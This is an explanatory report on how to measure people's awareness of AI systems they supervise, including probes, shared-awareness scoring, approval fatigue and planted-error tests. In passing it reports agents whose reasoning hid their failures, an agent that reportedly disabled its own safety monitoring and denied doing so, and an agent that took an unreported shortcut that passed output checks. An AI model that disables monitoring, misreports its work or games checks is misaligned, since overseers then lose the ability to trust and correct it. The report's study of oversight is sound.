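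After an update, an operator may still read the AI's current state correctly but have an outdated mental model of its rules. Suppose a new version of the AI waits until its estimate falls below 45% before it refills the tank. An operator who reads the 62% correctly but remembers the old rule will expect the valve to open in 12 minutes, when it will take 17. The freeze alone would show the wrong projection but not its cause. Repeating the written test after each update would show that the operator's mental model is out of date.

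### From transparent displays to test questions

Two frameworks connect the levels of SA to AI systems. One specifies what a machine should show, and the other starts from what a person needs.

The first comes from US military research. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) sets out three levels of information that an agent (a robot or software system with some autonomy) should give its operator. Level 1 is its current state, goals and plans. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account. Level 3 is what it predicts will happen, with the chance of success and any uncertainty. These levels are independent, so a display could include predictions without reasons, whereas in Endsley's model comprehension builds on perception, and projection builds on both.

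For the cooling plant, a level 1 display would show that the AI is holding the refill valve shut and that its target is to stay above 50%. Level 2 would add its estimate of 62% and its explanation for the fall, which is ordinary demand. Level 3 would add its forecast that it will open the valve in 12 minutes without interrupting the cooling. Experimenters can add one level at a time and measure what each contributes. But the model only describes what is on the screen, so experimenters need probes to find out whether the operator has taken in any of it.

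Sanneman and Shah supply such probes in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (2022). The framework has three levels of explanation, which cover what an AI system did or is doing, why it did so, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. As with SAGAT, designers use a task analysis to identify which of this information a particular person needs, then freeze a simulation and ask about it. Sanneman and Shah propose this method because they knew of no study of explainable AI that had comprehensively tested whether people had the information they needed. Studies had often asked people whether they felt they understood.

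The two frameworks put some items at different levels. Chen and colleagues put an agent's goals at level 1, as part of what it is doing, while Sanneman and Shah put them at level 2, because a goal can explain an action. Sanneman and Shah also extend level 3 to hypothetical cases. A question can start from a change, such as "What would the AI do if the sensor reported 45%?", or from an outcome, such as "What would the sensor have to report for the AI to open the valve now?" Either kind requires the operator to combine the rule with the current state, so these questions are harder to answer by copying from the screen.

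Their worked example shows how easily a test of agent SA can end up testing taskwork instead. An engineer and a scientist supervise a planetary rover that is searching for water. At a freeze, the engineer must state the battery's charge, the power needed to reach the next location, and whether the charge is enough for both the drive and the scientific work there. These are good SA probes, but an engineer could answer all three without knowing anything about how the rover chooses its route. Testing agent SA would require questions such as why the rover chose this location or which result would make it turn back.

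### Probes for four ways that automation fails

A task analysis identifies what operators need to know when the AI works properly. Analysts can identify what else operators need to know when it fails by starting from the ways automation goes wrong. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, by Skraaning and Jamieson, contains a taxonomy for this purpose. Skraaning has also presented the taxonomy in full.

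The taxonomy has four groups. In elementary failures, the automation breaks because of a programming error, a hardware fault or a loss of power. In systemic failures, the automation keeps running but the larger system around it goes wrong. The third group covers breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, such as the automation giving misleading advice or blocking an action the operator needs to take. The fourth covers people's and organisations' slips and misconceptions, including poor training and wrong mental models.

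Systemic failures are the hardest test of agent SA because the automation may look healthy throughout. Four of them yield the following probes.

| Failure | What happens in the simulator | Probe | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input | The level sensor drifts, and the AI's estimate follows it to 62% | Which of the readings that the AI uses is wrong, if any, and in which direction? | The level sensor, too high |
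| Automatic systems working against each other | The AI opens the refill valve while an automatic overflow guard, misled by its own sensor, opens the drain | Which automatic systems are changing the tank's level, and in which direction? | The AI up and the overflow guard down, with no inactive system named |
| Hidden fault | The AI makes up for a slow leak by opening the refill valve further every hour, so the level stays steady | How far open is the refill valve, and how far open is it normally at this demand? | 60–80% and 20–40% (the true figures are 70% and 30%) |
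| Operation outside design limits | A heatwave raises demand for cooling above anything in the AI's training records or tests | Is the plant within the conditions for which the AI was tested? If not, what is outside them? | No, and the demand for cooling |

Each answer scores 1 if both parts are right and 0 otherwise. Without the second part, an operator could pass the last probe half the time by guessing. In the second row, an operator who has noticed the refill but not the drain scores 0, which is harsh but reasonable, since that operator would expect the level to rise.

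The experimenters should use the same probes in matching runs without a fault. There, the correct answers are that no reading is wrong, the AI alone is changing the level, the valve is in its usual position, and conditions are within limits. Operators who suspect everything will do badly in these runs. The probe about wrong readings should come at the last freeze of a run, because it prompts operators to check the sensors.

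The scores for the four failures should stay separate, like the scores for the three levels of SA, because an operator who is good at spotting bad sensors may not know what the AI was tested for.

Some failures fit more than one category. A drifting sensor is a bad input, but it is also a hidden fault if the AI masks the sensor's disagreement with the flow meters. The experimenters can decide beforehand which category each scenario belongs to. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* describes the taxonomy as a classification by visible symptoms, useful for designing training scenarios, and proposes a complementary one based on the mechanisms of human-automation interaction. A commentary, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, questions whether sorting failures will directly show how to prevent them, but suggests it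 can help identify hazards during testing, which is all the probes need it to do.

Another commentary, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), emphasizes how well the interface conveys the automation's state, both when the automation fails and when it works as designed but an accident still follows. So if nothing on the screen shows the valve's usual position, a low score on the third probe reveals a gap in the display.

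The AI might supply some of the answers itself. *Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes that AI systems for safety-critical work continuously check for degraded inputs and for situations at or beyond the limits of their competence, and report any uncertainty to the operator. In the heatwave, the operator would only have to notice a warning. But the proposal is an architecture for a simulated air traffic control system, and the paper reports no test of whether it improves operators' awareness. Hildebrandt also points out that several AI agents built on the same model will probably make related errors, which weakens their checks on one another. A test of such a system would therefore need some runs in which the warning should appear but doesn't.

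### What happens when operators see more of the machine

In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, people watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. Each person used four displays. The first showed only level 1 information, the second added the main reason for the robot's actions, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty. The experimenters asked them SAGAT-style questions about the robot.

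Participants understood the robot's reasoning better with the third display than with the second, and predicted its future state better with the third than with either of the first two. The effect on comprehension was modest, with an eta squared (η², the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for) of about 0.06. It is also slightly odd, because the second display already included the reasons. Perhaps seeing the robot's predictions helped people understand its reasoning. The displays did not significantly affect level 1 SA or workload, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain.

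The most detailed recent experiment, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), gives a less clear-cut result. It tested 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, they did four tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target, and balancing fuel between tanks. An automatic system could take over any of these tasks. It used a model to estimate the aviator's workload, offering help when the estimate rose above one threshold and withdrawing it when the estimate fell below another.

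The researchers varied the display and the type of handoff. The transparent display showed the workload estimate and the thresholds, and let aviators partly adjust how the system made decisions. The opaque display showed only the switches for the four tasks. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the system took or returned the task automatically. Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of the four combinations, with SAGAT freezes during the work. The table gives the average SAGAT scores, from 0 to 1.

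| Display and handoff | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Opaque, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Transparent, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Transparent, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, which leaves out variation due to the other factors. The p-values are corrected for the number of tests.

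| SAGAT score | Effect of transparency | Effect of handoff | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.10 (p = 0.198) | 0.27 (p = 0.020) | 0.02 (p = 0.605) |
| Comprehension | 0.35 (p = 0.006) | 0.63 (p < 0.001) | 0.21 (p = 0.042) |
| Projection | 0.62 (p < 0.001) | 0.00 (p = 0.760) | 0.33 (p = 0.012) |

The panel lowered comprehension, mostly when handoffs were forced, and greatly raised projection. Voluntary handoffs raised comprehension but lowered perception. Neither the panel nor the type of handoff significantly affected any of the three SART scales, so aviators rated their own awareness about the same between conditions even though their SAGAT scores differed widely. Voluntary handoffs significantly changed trust, but the panel did not (p = 0.098).

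Vogl and colleagues write in their summary that opaque displays improved both comprehension and projection, but in their own averages, projection was worse with opaque displays. The mistake seems to come from a combined score they calculated to tell the two displays apart. Opaque displays scored higher on it, but projection enters the formula with a minus sign, so a higher score goes with worse projection.

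Something similar may have happened with workload, which the researchers say the panel increased. They reversed the sign of the two measures that differed significantly, multitasking efficiency and the score for watching the warning lights, so that higher values would mean more workload. Before the reversal, efficiency was 0.76 and 0.83 with the panel and 0.62 and 0.64 without it, and the warning-light scores were also slightly better with the panel. Aviators' own workload ratings did not differ significantly. The published figures therefore give little support to the advice that Army aircraft should use opaque displays by default.

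The content of the probes matters as much as the scores. The example comprehension probe, "Which tasks were automated at any point over the previous round?", tests agent SA, while the example perception probe is about the warning lights, which are part of the taskwork. For projection, aviators had to say how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate their workload. These prompts appeared every 30 seconds, regardless of what the automation would do next, so a better projection score is not evidence that the panel helped aviators predict the machine.

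The projection scores are also fragile. With the opaque display and forced handoffs, the average was 0.21 and the standard deviation was 0.41. Five perfect scores and 19 zeros would produce the same figures. In the other three conditions, the standard deviation was between 0.14 and 0.24. The low average may therefore be due to very few questions per person, or to something unusual in how that condition was scored.

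Voluntary handoffs had the largest effect on comprehension, but part of that effect may reflect the question used to measure it, because people who hand over tasks themselves have an extra reason to remember which ones they handed over. Some may also have had little to remember. In the voluntary conditions, aviators relied on automation for an average of 15% of the time with the opaque display and 9% with the transparent one, with standard deviations of 28 and 20 points. Standard deviations so much larger than the averages suggest that many aviators hardly used the automation. To separate knowledge of the machine from memory of one's own choices, the researchers could have asked why the system had suggested taking over a task, or which task it would take next. The panel contained information relevant to both questions, so they would also have tested the knowledge it was meant to provide.

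Results from other experiments tend to favor transparency. The National Academies cite a 2022 paper in which Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies and found significant support for the idea that transparency helps counter out-of-the-loop problems. The National Academies also note that studies differ widely in what they show people as "transparency". A panel about the operator's workload and a display of a robot's predictions have little in common, so there is no reason to expect transparency to have a single effect on SA.

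### Do people who can explain the AI also catch its errors?

An operator in the cooling plant could answer nearly every agent SA probe correctly and still let the pumps draw air. The operator could report that the AI is holding the valve shut because its estimate is 62%, that it attributes the fall to ordinary demand, and that it will open the valve in 12 minutes, without noticing that the AI is wrong.

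Explanations might even make such errors harder to catch. According to the National Academies, research has found that explanations increase trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they add no meaningful information. A fluent reason for keeping the valve shut may reassure an operator who would otherwise have checked the flow meters.

The best evidence on catching errors comes from experiments in which an AI planner recommended how to deploy unmanned vehicles and was sometimes wrong. In a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, adding the planner's reasons to the basic plan increased correct acceptance of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty increased correct acceptance by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. Acceptance of good advice did not fall, so the participants had not simply become more suspicious. According to Chen and colleagues,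 the display that added uncertainty also added predictions, so uncertainty alone may not explain the last gain. Stowers and colleagues added the two separately in a replication and found that people performed best when the display included uncertainty, although they took longer to respond.

Showing uncertainty made no difference to SAGAT-style scores in the robot experiment, but here it seems to have helped people reject bad advice. The tasks differed, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest, though, that researchers could discard a useful display if they judged it only by how well people answer questions about the machine.

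More explanation does not always help, either. Chen and colleagues also describe two experiments with RoboLeader, an AI agent that suggested new routes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. In the first, participants had information only about their original route. Those who saw a reason for a change, such as dense fog ahead, chose routes better and were less complacent than those who saw only the suggestion. When the message also included how old that information was, performance and complacency were about the same as with no reason, and participants reported more trust than with the reason alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that participants found the age of the information hard to interpret.

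In the second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, people who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when the agent gave reasons, but not when it gave none. Reporting only the average for each display could hide this difference.

None of these results directly shows whether the people who understood the AI were the ones who caught its errors. The robot experiment measured understanding, while the planner experiments measured whether people accepted or rejected advice. The Army experiment could have measured both, because the researchers set the automation to score only about 80% on most tasks and made some of its mistakes noticeable, for example by playing static when it chose a wrong radio channel. But their measures of SA did not include catching those mistakes.

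In a combined test for the cooling plant, experimenters would freeze the run and ask the operator why the AI is keeping the valve shut, and then whether it should be. After the freeze, they would record whether the operator opens the valve by hand. They would randomly assign operators to a display with or without explanations. Capable operators are likely to be good at both explaining the AI and handling the valve correctly, so simply comparing those who can explain the AI with those who can't would exaggerate the value of being able to explain it. The AI would make an error in half the runs.

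Suppose that without explanations, 50% of operators can say why the valve is shut, 40% override the AI when it is wrong, and 10% override it when it is right. If explanations raise the share who can say why the valve is shut to 90% but leave both override rates unchanged, they have improved agent SA without making the plant safer. If the override rate rises to 70% when the AI is wrong but also to 40% when it is right, the gap is still 30 points, and operators have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good decisions from bad ones. The explanations would have helped operators judge the AI if, for example, the override rate rose to 70% when it was wrong and stayed at 10% when it was right.

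## How can awareness be measured when people work with AI agents as a team?

An operator can correctly judge that the AI is wrong and still leave the refill valve shut because they think a colleague is about to open it. This operator lacks teamwork SA, the awareness of who does what. To measure this in the illustrative cooling plant example, experimenters could freeze the simulation and ask the operator who must open the valve in an emergency, which jobs the AI has taken over in the past hour, and whether the AI has received the message that a technician is at the tank.

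Operators can learn their duties once in training if those duties never change. The National Academies point out that when tasks move between person and AI during the work, each needs an up-to-date picture of who is doing what. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, distinguish role specification (giving each member a defined job) from role fluidity (letting members exchange jobs). The more fluid the roles are, the more often experimenters need to ask about them, and some of the simulation freezes should come just after a job has moved from one member to another.

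Some mistakes about who does what can be found only by comparing the operator's answers with the AI's. If the operator expects the AI to open a valve but the AI's plan leaves that to the operator, nobody opens it. If both plan to open it, they may send the valve conflicting commands.

### Computing shared SA

To compute shared SA, analysts first list the information that both the person and the AI need. At a freeze, they record the person's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer for each item. Suppose the list for the cooling plant has ten items.

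| Items | Number | Operator | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve position, AI's mode, pump speed, water temperature, who opens the valve in an emergency | 5 | Right | Right |
| Tank's level, cause of the fall, time left | 3 | Wrong | Wrong, with the same answers |
| Whether a technician is at the tank | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| Who starts the standby pump this afternoon | 1 | Wrong | Right |

The operator and the AI give the same answer on eight of ten items, so their agreement is 80%. Each is right on six, so each is 60% accurate. They give the same correct answer on only five, or 50%.

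This team would look good if judged by agreement alone, but three of its eight matching answers are wrong, and those three concern the emergency. The operator got the 62% from the AI's display, so that match shows only that the operator could read the display. Two independent sources that were each 60% accurate would both be wrong on an average of 1.6 items out of ten, often with different answers, so three identical errors suggest a common cause. The operator is right about only one of the four items that the AI has wrong and is therefore a weak check on the AI.

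The National Academies expect many mismatches in human-AI teams, because people and AI systems take in information through different sensors and interpret it differently. The cooling plant has the opposite problem, because the operator and the AI both rely on the same faulty level sensor. Better communication could correct the two items that only one of them got right, bringing the team to at most seven correct answers out of ten. Correcting the three errors they share would require a source that does not depend on that sensor.

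The choice of items also affects the result. If analysts add ten easy items that both sides get right, agreement rises to 90% and each side's accuracy to 80%, but the three shared errors remain. Analysts can keep these errors visible by reporting the four counts in the table and naming the items behind each.

Asking people to rate their team's awareness is a poor substitute for measuring it. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026), a review of 51 publications, describes an experiment in which people worked with another person they believed was an AI. They rated the team's shared thinking lower, even though the match between the members' mental models was not significantly affected.

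### What counts as the AI's answer?

The computation needs an answer from the AI. Experimenters can get one in several ways, none of which requires assuming that the AI is conscious. When the National Academies refer to an AI system's "self-awareness", they mean only that it tracks its own performance and limits.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which data reached the AI and what it did | They do not show how the AI interpreted the data |
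| Stated plans and explanations | What the AI has told the operator | They may not match what the AI does |
| Internal states | Whether the AI contains information about, say, a leak | The information may play no part in its decisions |
| Runs of a copy | What the AI would do next from the same starting point | They are only as realistic as the simulation |

Logs are enough for simple items. In the cooling plant, the software stores the estimate of 62% and the command that keeps the valve shut. An agent built on a language model may not store a number for its estimate of the level, and its records can be very long. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five cooperating agents that had to find the two US cities farthest apart from west to east among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages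 totalling 7,230 words.

Stated plans are easier to read but less reliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents' written reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions and their reports concealed failures. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that, by OpenAI's account, one agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. An agent's statement is therefore good evidence of what the operator has been told, but experimenters have to check it before using it as evidence of anything else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions, and giving it tasks it can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports that it couldn't complete them.

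Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, want researchers to assess the AI's awareness at the same three levels as the person's. They suggest using evidence of which inputs the AI gives most weight to assess perception, and techniques that translate its internal activity into human concepts to assess comprehension. In the cooling plant, researchers could first identify how the AI's internal activity differs between runs with and without a leak, then look for that difference during the test. Finding it would show that the AI has information about the leak, but the AI might still set the valve without using that information.

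For projection, Lou and colleagues propose measuring how far ahead the system forecasts, how many alternatives it considers and how often it revises its forecast. They call the match between the person's forecast and the AI's "projection congruence", which also covers how each weighs competing goals. They don't specify a formula, but one simple option is to have both give probabilities for the same outcomes and add up the smaller probability for each outcome. Suppose the AI gives a 98% chance that the cooling will survive if the operator does nothing and a 2% chance that it will fail, while the operator gives 90% and 10%. The overlap is 90 + 2, or 92%, yet both forecasts are badly wrong because the pumps will draw air in eight minutes. Like agreement, congruence can be high when both sides are wrong, so the forecasts also need to be scored against the outcome.

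In a simulator, the best option is often to run a copy of the AI. At the freeze, experimenters copy the AI with its memory and settings and let the copy continue. If its behaviour varies from run to run, they repeat this and report how often it opens the valve in time. They can also question the copy and then delete it. A question such as "Is the tank leaking?" might prompt the copy to check the flow meters, as it might prompt a person, but it can't affect the original AI. Experimenters can't copy a human operator, so in this respect the AI is easier to test without disturbing it.

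The result applies only to that version of the AI. Lou and colleagues stress that an agent's behaviour may change as its supplier updates it, as it gains new tools or as its memory fills up. Their paper is conceptual and reports no data, so it is still unknown how well these measures would work together in a real test.

### Testing the team while it works

Comparing answers shows what each member had right at one moment, but not whether the team can use that knowledge. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* that a team's awareness emerges from interaction, and that adding up its members' scores misses it.

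In one framework, the person and the AI each go through a cycle of sampling the world, updating a mental model and acting. A third cycle joins the two. It consists of three parts: "teaming understanding", which is what the members jointly understand about the team, the task and communication; "teaming control", which is how they divide and carry out the work; and the world they both act on. Information enters the joint cycle only if one member passes it to the other.

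Their example of a self-driving car shows why communication needs its own probes. A driver is watching a film while the car drives itself. The task and the division of labour are the same for both driver and car. But the car's system has no information that the film is occupying the driver's eyes and ears, so the driver may miss its flashing light and warning sound. A probe about who is driving would not detect this problem.

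Gao and colleagues consider a single test after the task unreliable because the team's understanding keeps changing. They recommend two existing methods, SAGAT with the whole team and CAST (Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams). SAGAT currently captures only a small part of what they mean by teaming SA, so they would extend its probes to cover what members understand, how far they have progressed from perception to projection, and which information they prioritize. In CAST, experimenters introduce an unexpected "roadblock" and score how team members notice it, tell one another about it and respond together.

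A roadblock in the cooling plant might be a broken link between the AI and the refill valve. The AI can detect that its command failed, the operator can phone the technician, and the technician can turn the valve by hand. The team passes if the information gets from the AI to the technician in time. The score depends on both what the team knows and what it does, so evaluators still need a few probes to find out where a response failed.

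Josten reports that teams of people and synthetic teammates have scored significantly lower on CAST than all-human teams. Researchers often attribute this to the synthetic teammates' failure to anticipate what others need when something unexpected happens. The studies in the review date from 2010 to 2025, and some of the synthetic teammates they tested were much less capable than today's agents. The finding is a reason to test new systems with roadblocks, but it can't be used to predict how those systems will perform.

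Josten counts an exchange as evidence of team cognition only if it carries information relevant to the task, another member takes the information up, and it changes the team's understanding or plan. Software can record every message, but counting them can mislead. In one study in the review, researchers rearranged a submarine control room so that the crew sat in a circle facing inward, and the crew talked less but completed more of its tasks. In the cooling plant, an alert that the operator clicks away has not been taken up, whereas the operator's report of the leak has been if the AI then changes its plan for the valve.

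### Supervising many agents, or very fast ones

So far, this report has considered an operator who has one AI system and enough time to think about it. A person who supervises many agents, or a very fast process, needs to know different things.

A person who approves each action can prevent a mistake, but some processes run too fast for this. For example, the cooling plant's AI might make 50 small valve adjustments a second. The National Academies describe supervision of such processes as "on the loop". The supervisor isn't expected to step in before an error occurs, but can switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on.

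| | Approving each action | Overseeing a process too fast to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| What the person can do | Stop a single action beforehand | Stop or redirect the whole process |
| What the person must know | What the action will change, whether it is reversible and what supports it | Whether results are within limits, whether conditions have changed and what stopping would do |
| Example of a probe | What will happen to the tank's level if you approve this? | If you switch the AI off now, what position will the valves go to? |

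In the second case, experimenters should measure how long the supervisor takes to notice that the process has gone wrong and stop it, since asking about the latest adjustment would be pointless. If that takes 30 seconds, the AI will have made 1,500 more adjustments. Designers then have to ensure that the plant can withstand that many bad adjustments, because the supervisor can't prevent them, however good their SA is.

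With many agents, the supervisor runs out of time even if each agent is slow. If one person supervises 20 agents and each requests approval every five minutes, the person receives 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds. If a proper check takes a minute, the person can properly check only a quarter of them.

Someone who monitors six remotely operated ships needs to know which ship will need help first and how soon, more than every ship's speed and heading. Experimenters can ask about this in a freeze probe. They should also ask about the other five ships just after the operator has spent several minutes on one. Josten warns that time delays and limited bandwidth in remote operations can widen the gap between what an automated system does and what the operator expects. Because the display may show where a ship was some seconds ago, experimenters have to score answers against the ship's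 actual position.

Josten's review advises against relying on any single measure. Freeze probes give only snapshots, while network methods, which map who passes what information to whom, follow the work continuously but need detailed modelling of the task. The review is less helpful for judging how many ships are too many, because it excluded studies of single operators with no team dimension.

Researchers can also ask supervisors how many agents they could handle. The survey for *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for people who run several coding agents at once, includes a question about how many agents they could comfortably supervise, with options from one to eight or more. This question measures comfort, so to measure capacity, experimenters would have to add agents one at a time and find the number at which supervisors' accuracy on probes or detection of errors falls below an acceptable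 level.

### When oversight is only nominal

If a check takes a minute and people have only 15 seconds for it, their approval becomes a formality. Passi and Singh call oversight nominal when a pause button or approval prompt gives the appearance of supervision without the conditions for it. They say people must know what the system can and can't do, observe what it is doing, have control over how it works, and be able to intervene in time. In the systems they have observed, developers mostly provide the means to intervene and neglect the knowledge and observation people need to tell when to use them.

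Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory provides an example. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and would have passed a check of the output. The laboratory discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked. A supervisor asked only for the result would also have answered correctly, so probes also have to cover how the agent reached it.

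Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because users who face one approval prompt after another stop reading them, and those who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill they need to judge it. They also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

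The first part of this argument has better support than the rest. Mitchell and colleagues take much of their evidence for lost skills from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and they describe the feedback loop as a possibility. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often within a long plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

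Interviews and surveys suggest that users are aware of some of these problems. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Besides reviewing finished work, the developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it run. But they also used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 67.0% checked the agent's reasoning or logs, and 62.6% had doubts about actions that agents claimed to be taking. Samir Passi co-wrote the interview study, the position paper and the Data & Society report, so the agreement among them does not come from three independent teams.

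### Quizzing people about what their agents did

Experiments that quiz supervisors on what an agent did are still rare. The closest is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students did not know they would be quizzed on their own code. The table shows the share of correct answers.

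| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but did significantly worse on the first three kinds of question. On the second kind, where guessing would score 50%, they barely recognised their own code. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the two versions did the same thing and a person can understand a program without remembering its wording. The difference in knowing what the code was for is more worrying. The groups were about equal on the last kind of question, which is closest to projection, although Balepur and colleagues suspect that these questions may have been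 too easy.

How people reviewed the agent's edits also seemed to matter. The seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the quiz, and the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. But the students who reviewed file by file also knew more about web programming beforehand, and both groups were very small.

The quiz tested knowledge of a finished product, while studies of agents that operate a web browser come closer to measuring awareness of the agent's actions. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), many participants watched the agent attentively but missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and so could not accurately recall what it had done. One participant mistook a technical description of the web page for the agent's reasoning.

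Confidence is also a poor measure of awareness when people work with AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A company that judged this display by users' ratings would overestimate how much it improved oversight.

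In a more direct experiment, researchers would stop an agent partway through a job and ask its supervisor what the agent has changed, which instructions, if any, it has not followed, and which of its actions nobody can undo. In half the runs, the agent would depart from its instructions in a way the supervisor could detect. Researchers would compare supervisors who approve every step with those who review the work in batches, to see which arrangement leaves them better informed.

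### Escalation, sampling and planted errors

If people can't check everything, designers have to choose what they check. With escalation, the system handles routine actions itself and refers the others to a person. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions, and Anthropic and Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core weakness. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of two safeguards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and one that refers 500. The second can be less safe because the reviewer tires and starts to approve everything.

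Whether escalation helps depends on how well the system chooses which actions to escalate. Suppose ten of an agent's 500 daily actions are harmful, and a tired reviewer who sees all 500 catches three of them, or 30%. If the system escalates only 50 actions, including eight harmful ones, and the less tired reviewer catches 80% of those, the reviewer catches about six. But if the 50 include only three harmful actions, the reviewer catches two or three, which is no better than before. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

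Sending actions to a person when the AI reports low confidence would fail in the cooling plant, where the AI reports 95% confidence in a wrong estimate. Random sampling can catch such errors because it doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. If 1% of routine actions are faulty, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault, and the action may already have done damage by then, so sampling is best for reversible actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sends irreversible, unusual or low-confidence ones to people.

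Both arrangements reduce what the supervisor sees, so they could also reduce SA. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for people to keep them engaged and skilled. It also recommends planting known errors among the requests for approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same test and call the planted errors "canaries". This is one of the few measures of awareness that work during real operations, but it needs a safeguard that stops the planted action if the reviewer approves it.

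A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The score should be reported with the share of good actions the reviewer rejected, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, including errors that leave the output looking right, as the fruit-fly shortcut did. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking review times too, since reviewers who get faster while their approval rates stay steady may be paying less attention. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start to work for the score. For example, a reviewer who knows that managers track review times can leave each request open for longer.

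## Can sensors track awareness while the work goes on?

Planted errors test a reviewer only when one comes up, and freeze probes need a simulation that experimenters can stop. Between tests, an operator can lose track of the plant without anyone noticing. This matters most when a machine is about to hand back control. In the cooling plant, the AI might meet a fault it can't handle and pass control of the refill valve to an operator who has spent the last 20 minutes on paperwork.

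A measure that ran continuously and asked nothing of the operator would help. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, suggest that automation could take on more tasks while the operator's SA is high, give some back as it declines, and step in if it becomes critically low. Separate scores for the three levels would allow more specific help, such as extra alerts for poor perception or a predictive display for poor projection. (The Endsley on this team is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.)

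### What the sensors record

| Method | What it records | What researchers calculate from it |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Gaze direction, blinks and pupil size | Where people look, for how long and in what order |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, through electrodes on the scalp | Signal strength in several frequency bands, and indices of engagement based on them |
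| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | How much light the blood in the front of the brain absorbs | Changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity |
| Heart measures | The timing of heartbeats, from electrodes on the chest or a light sensor on the wrist | Heart rate and its variability |
| Skin conductance | How well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweating | The number and size of brief rises |

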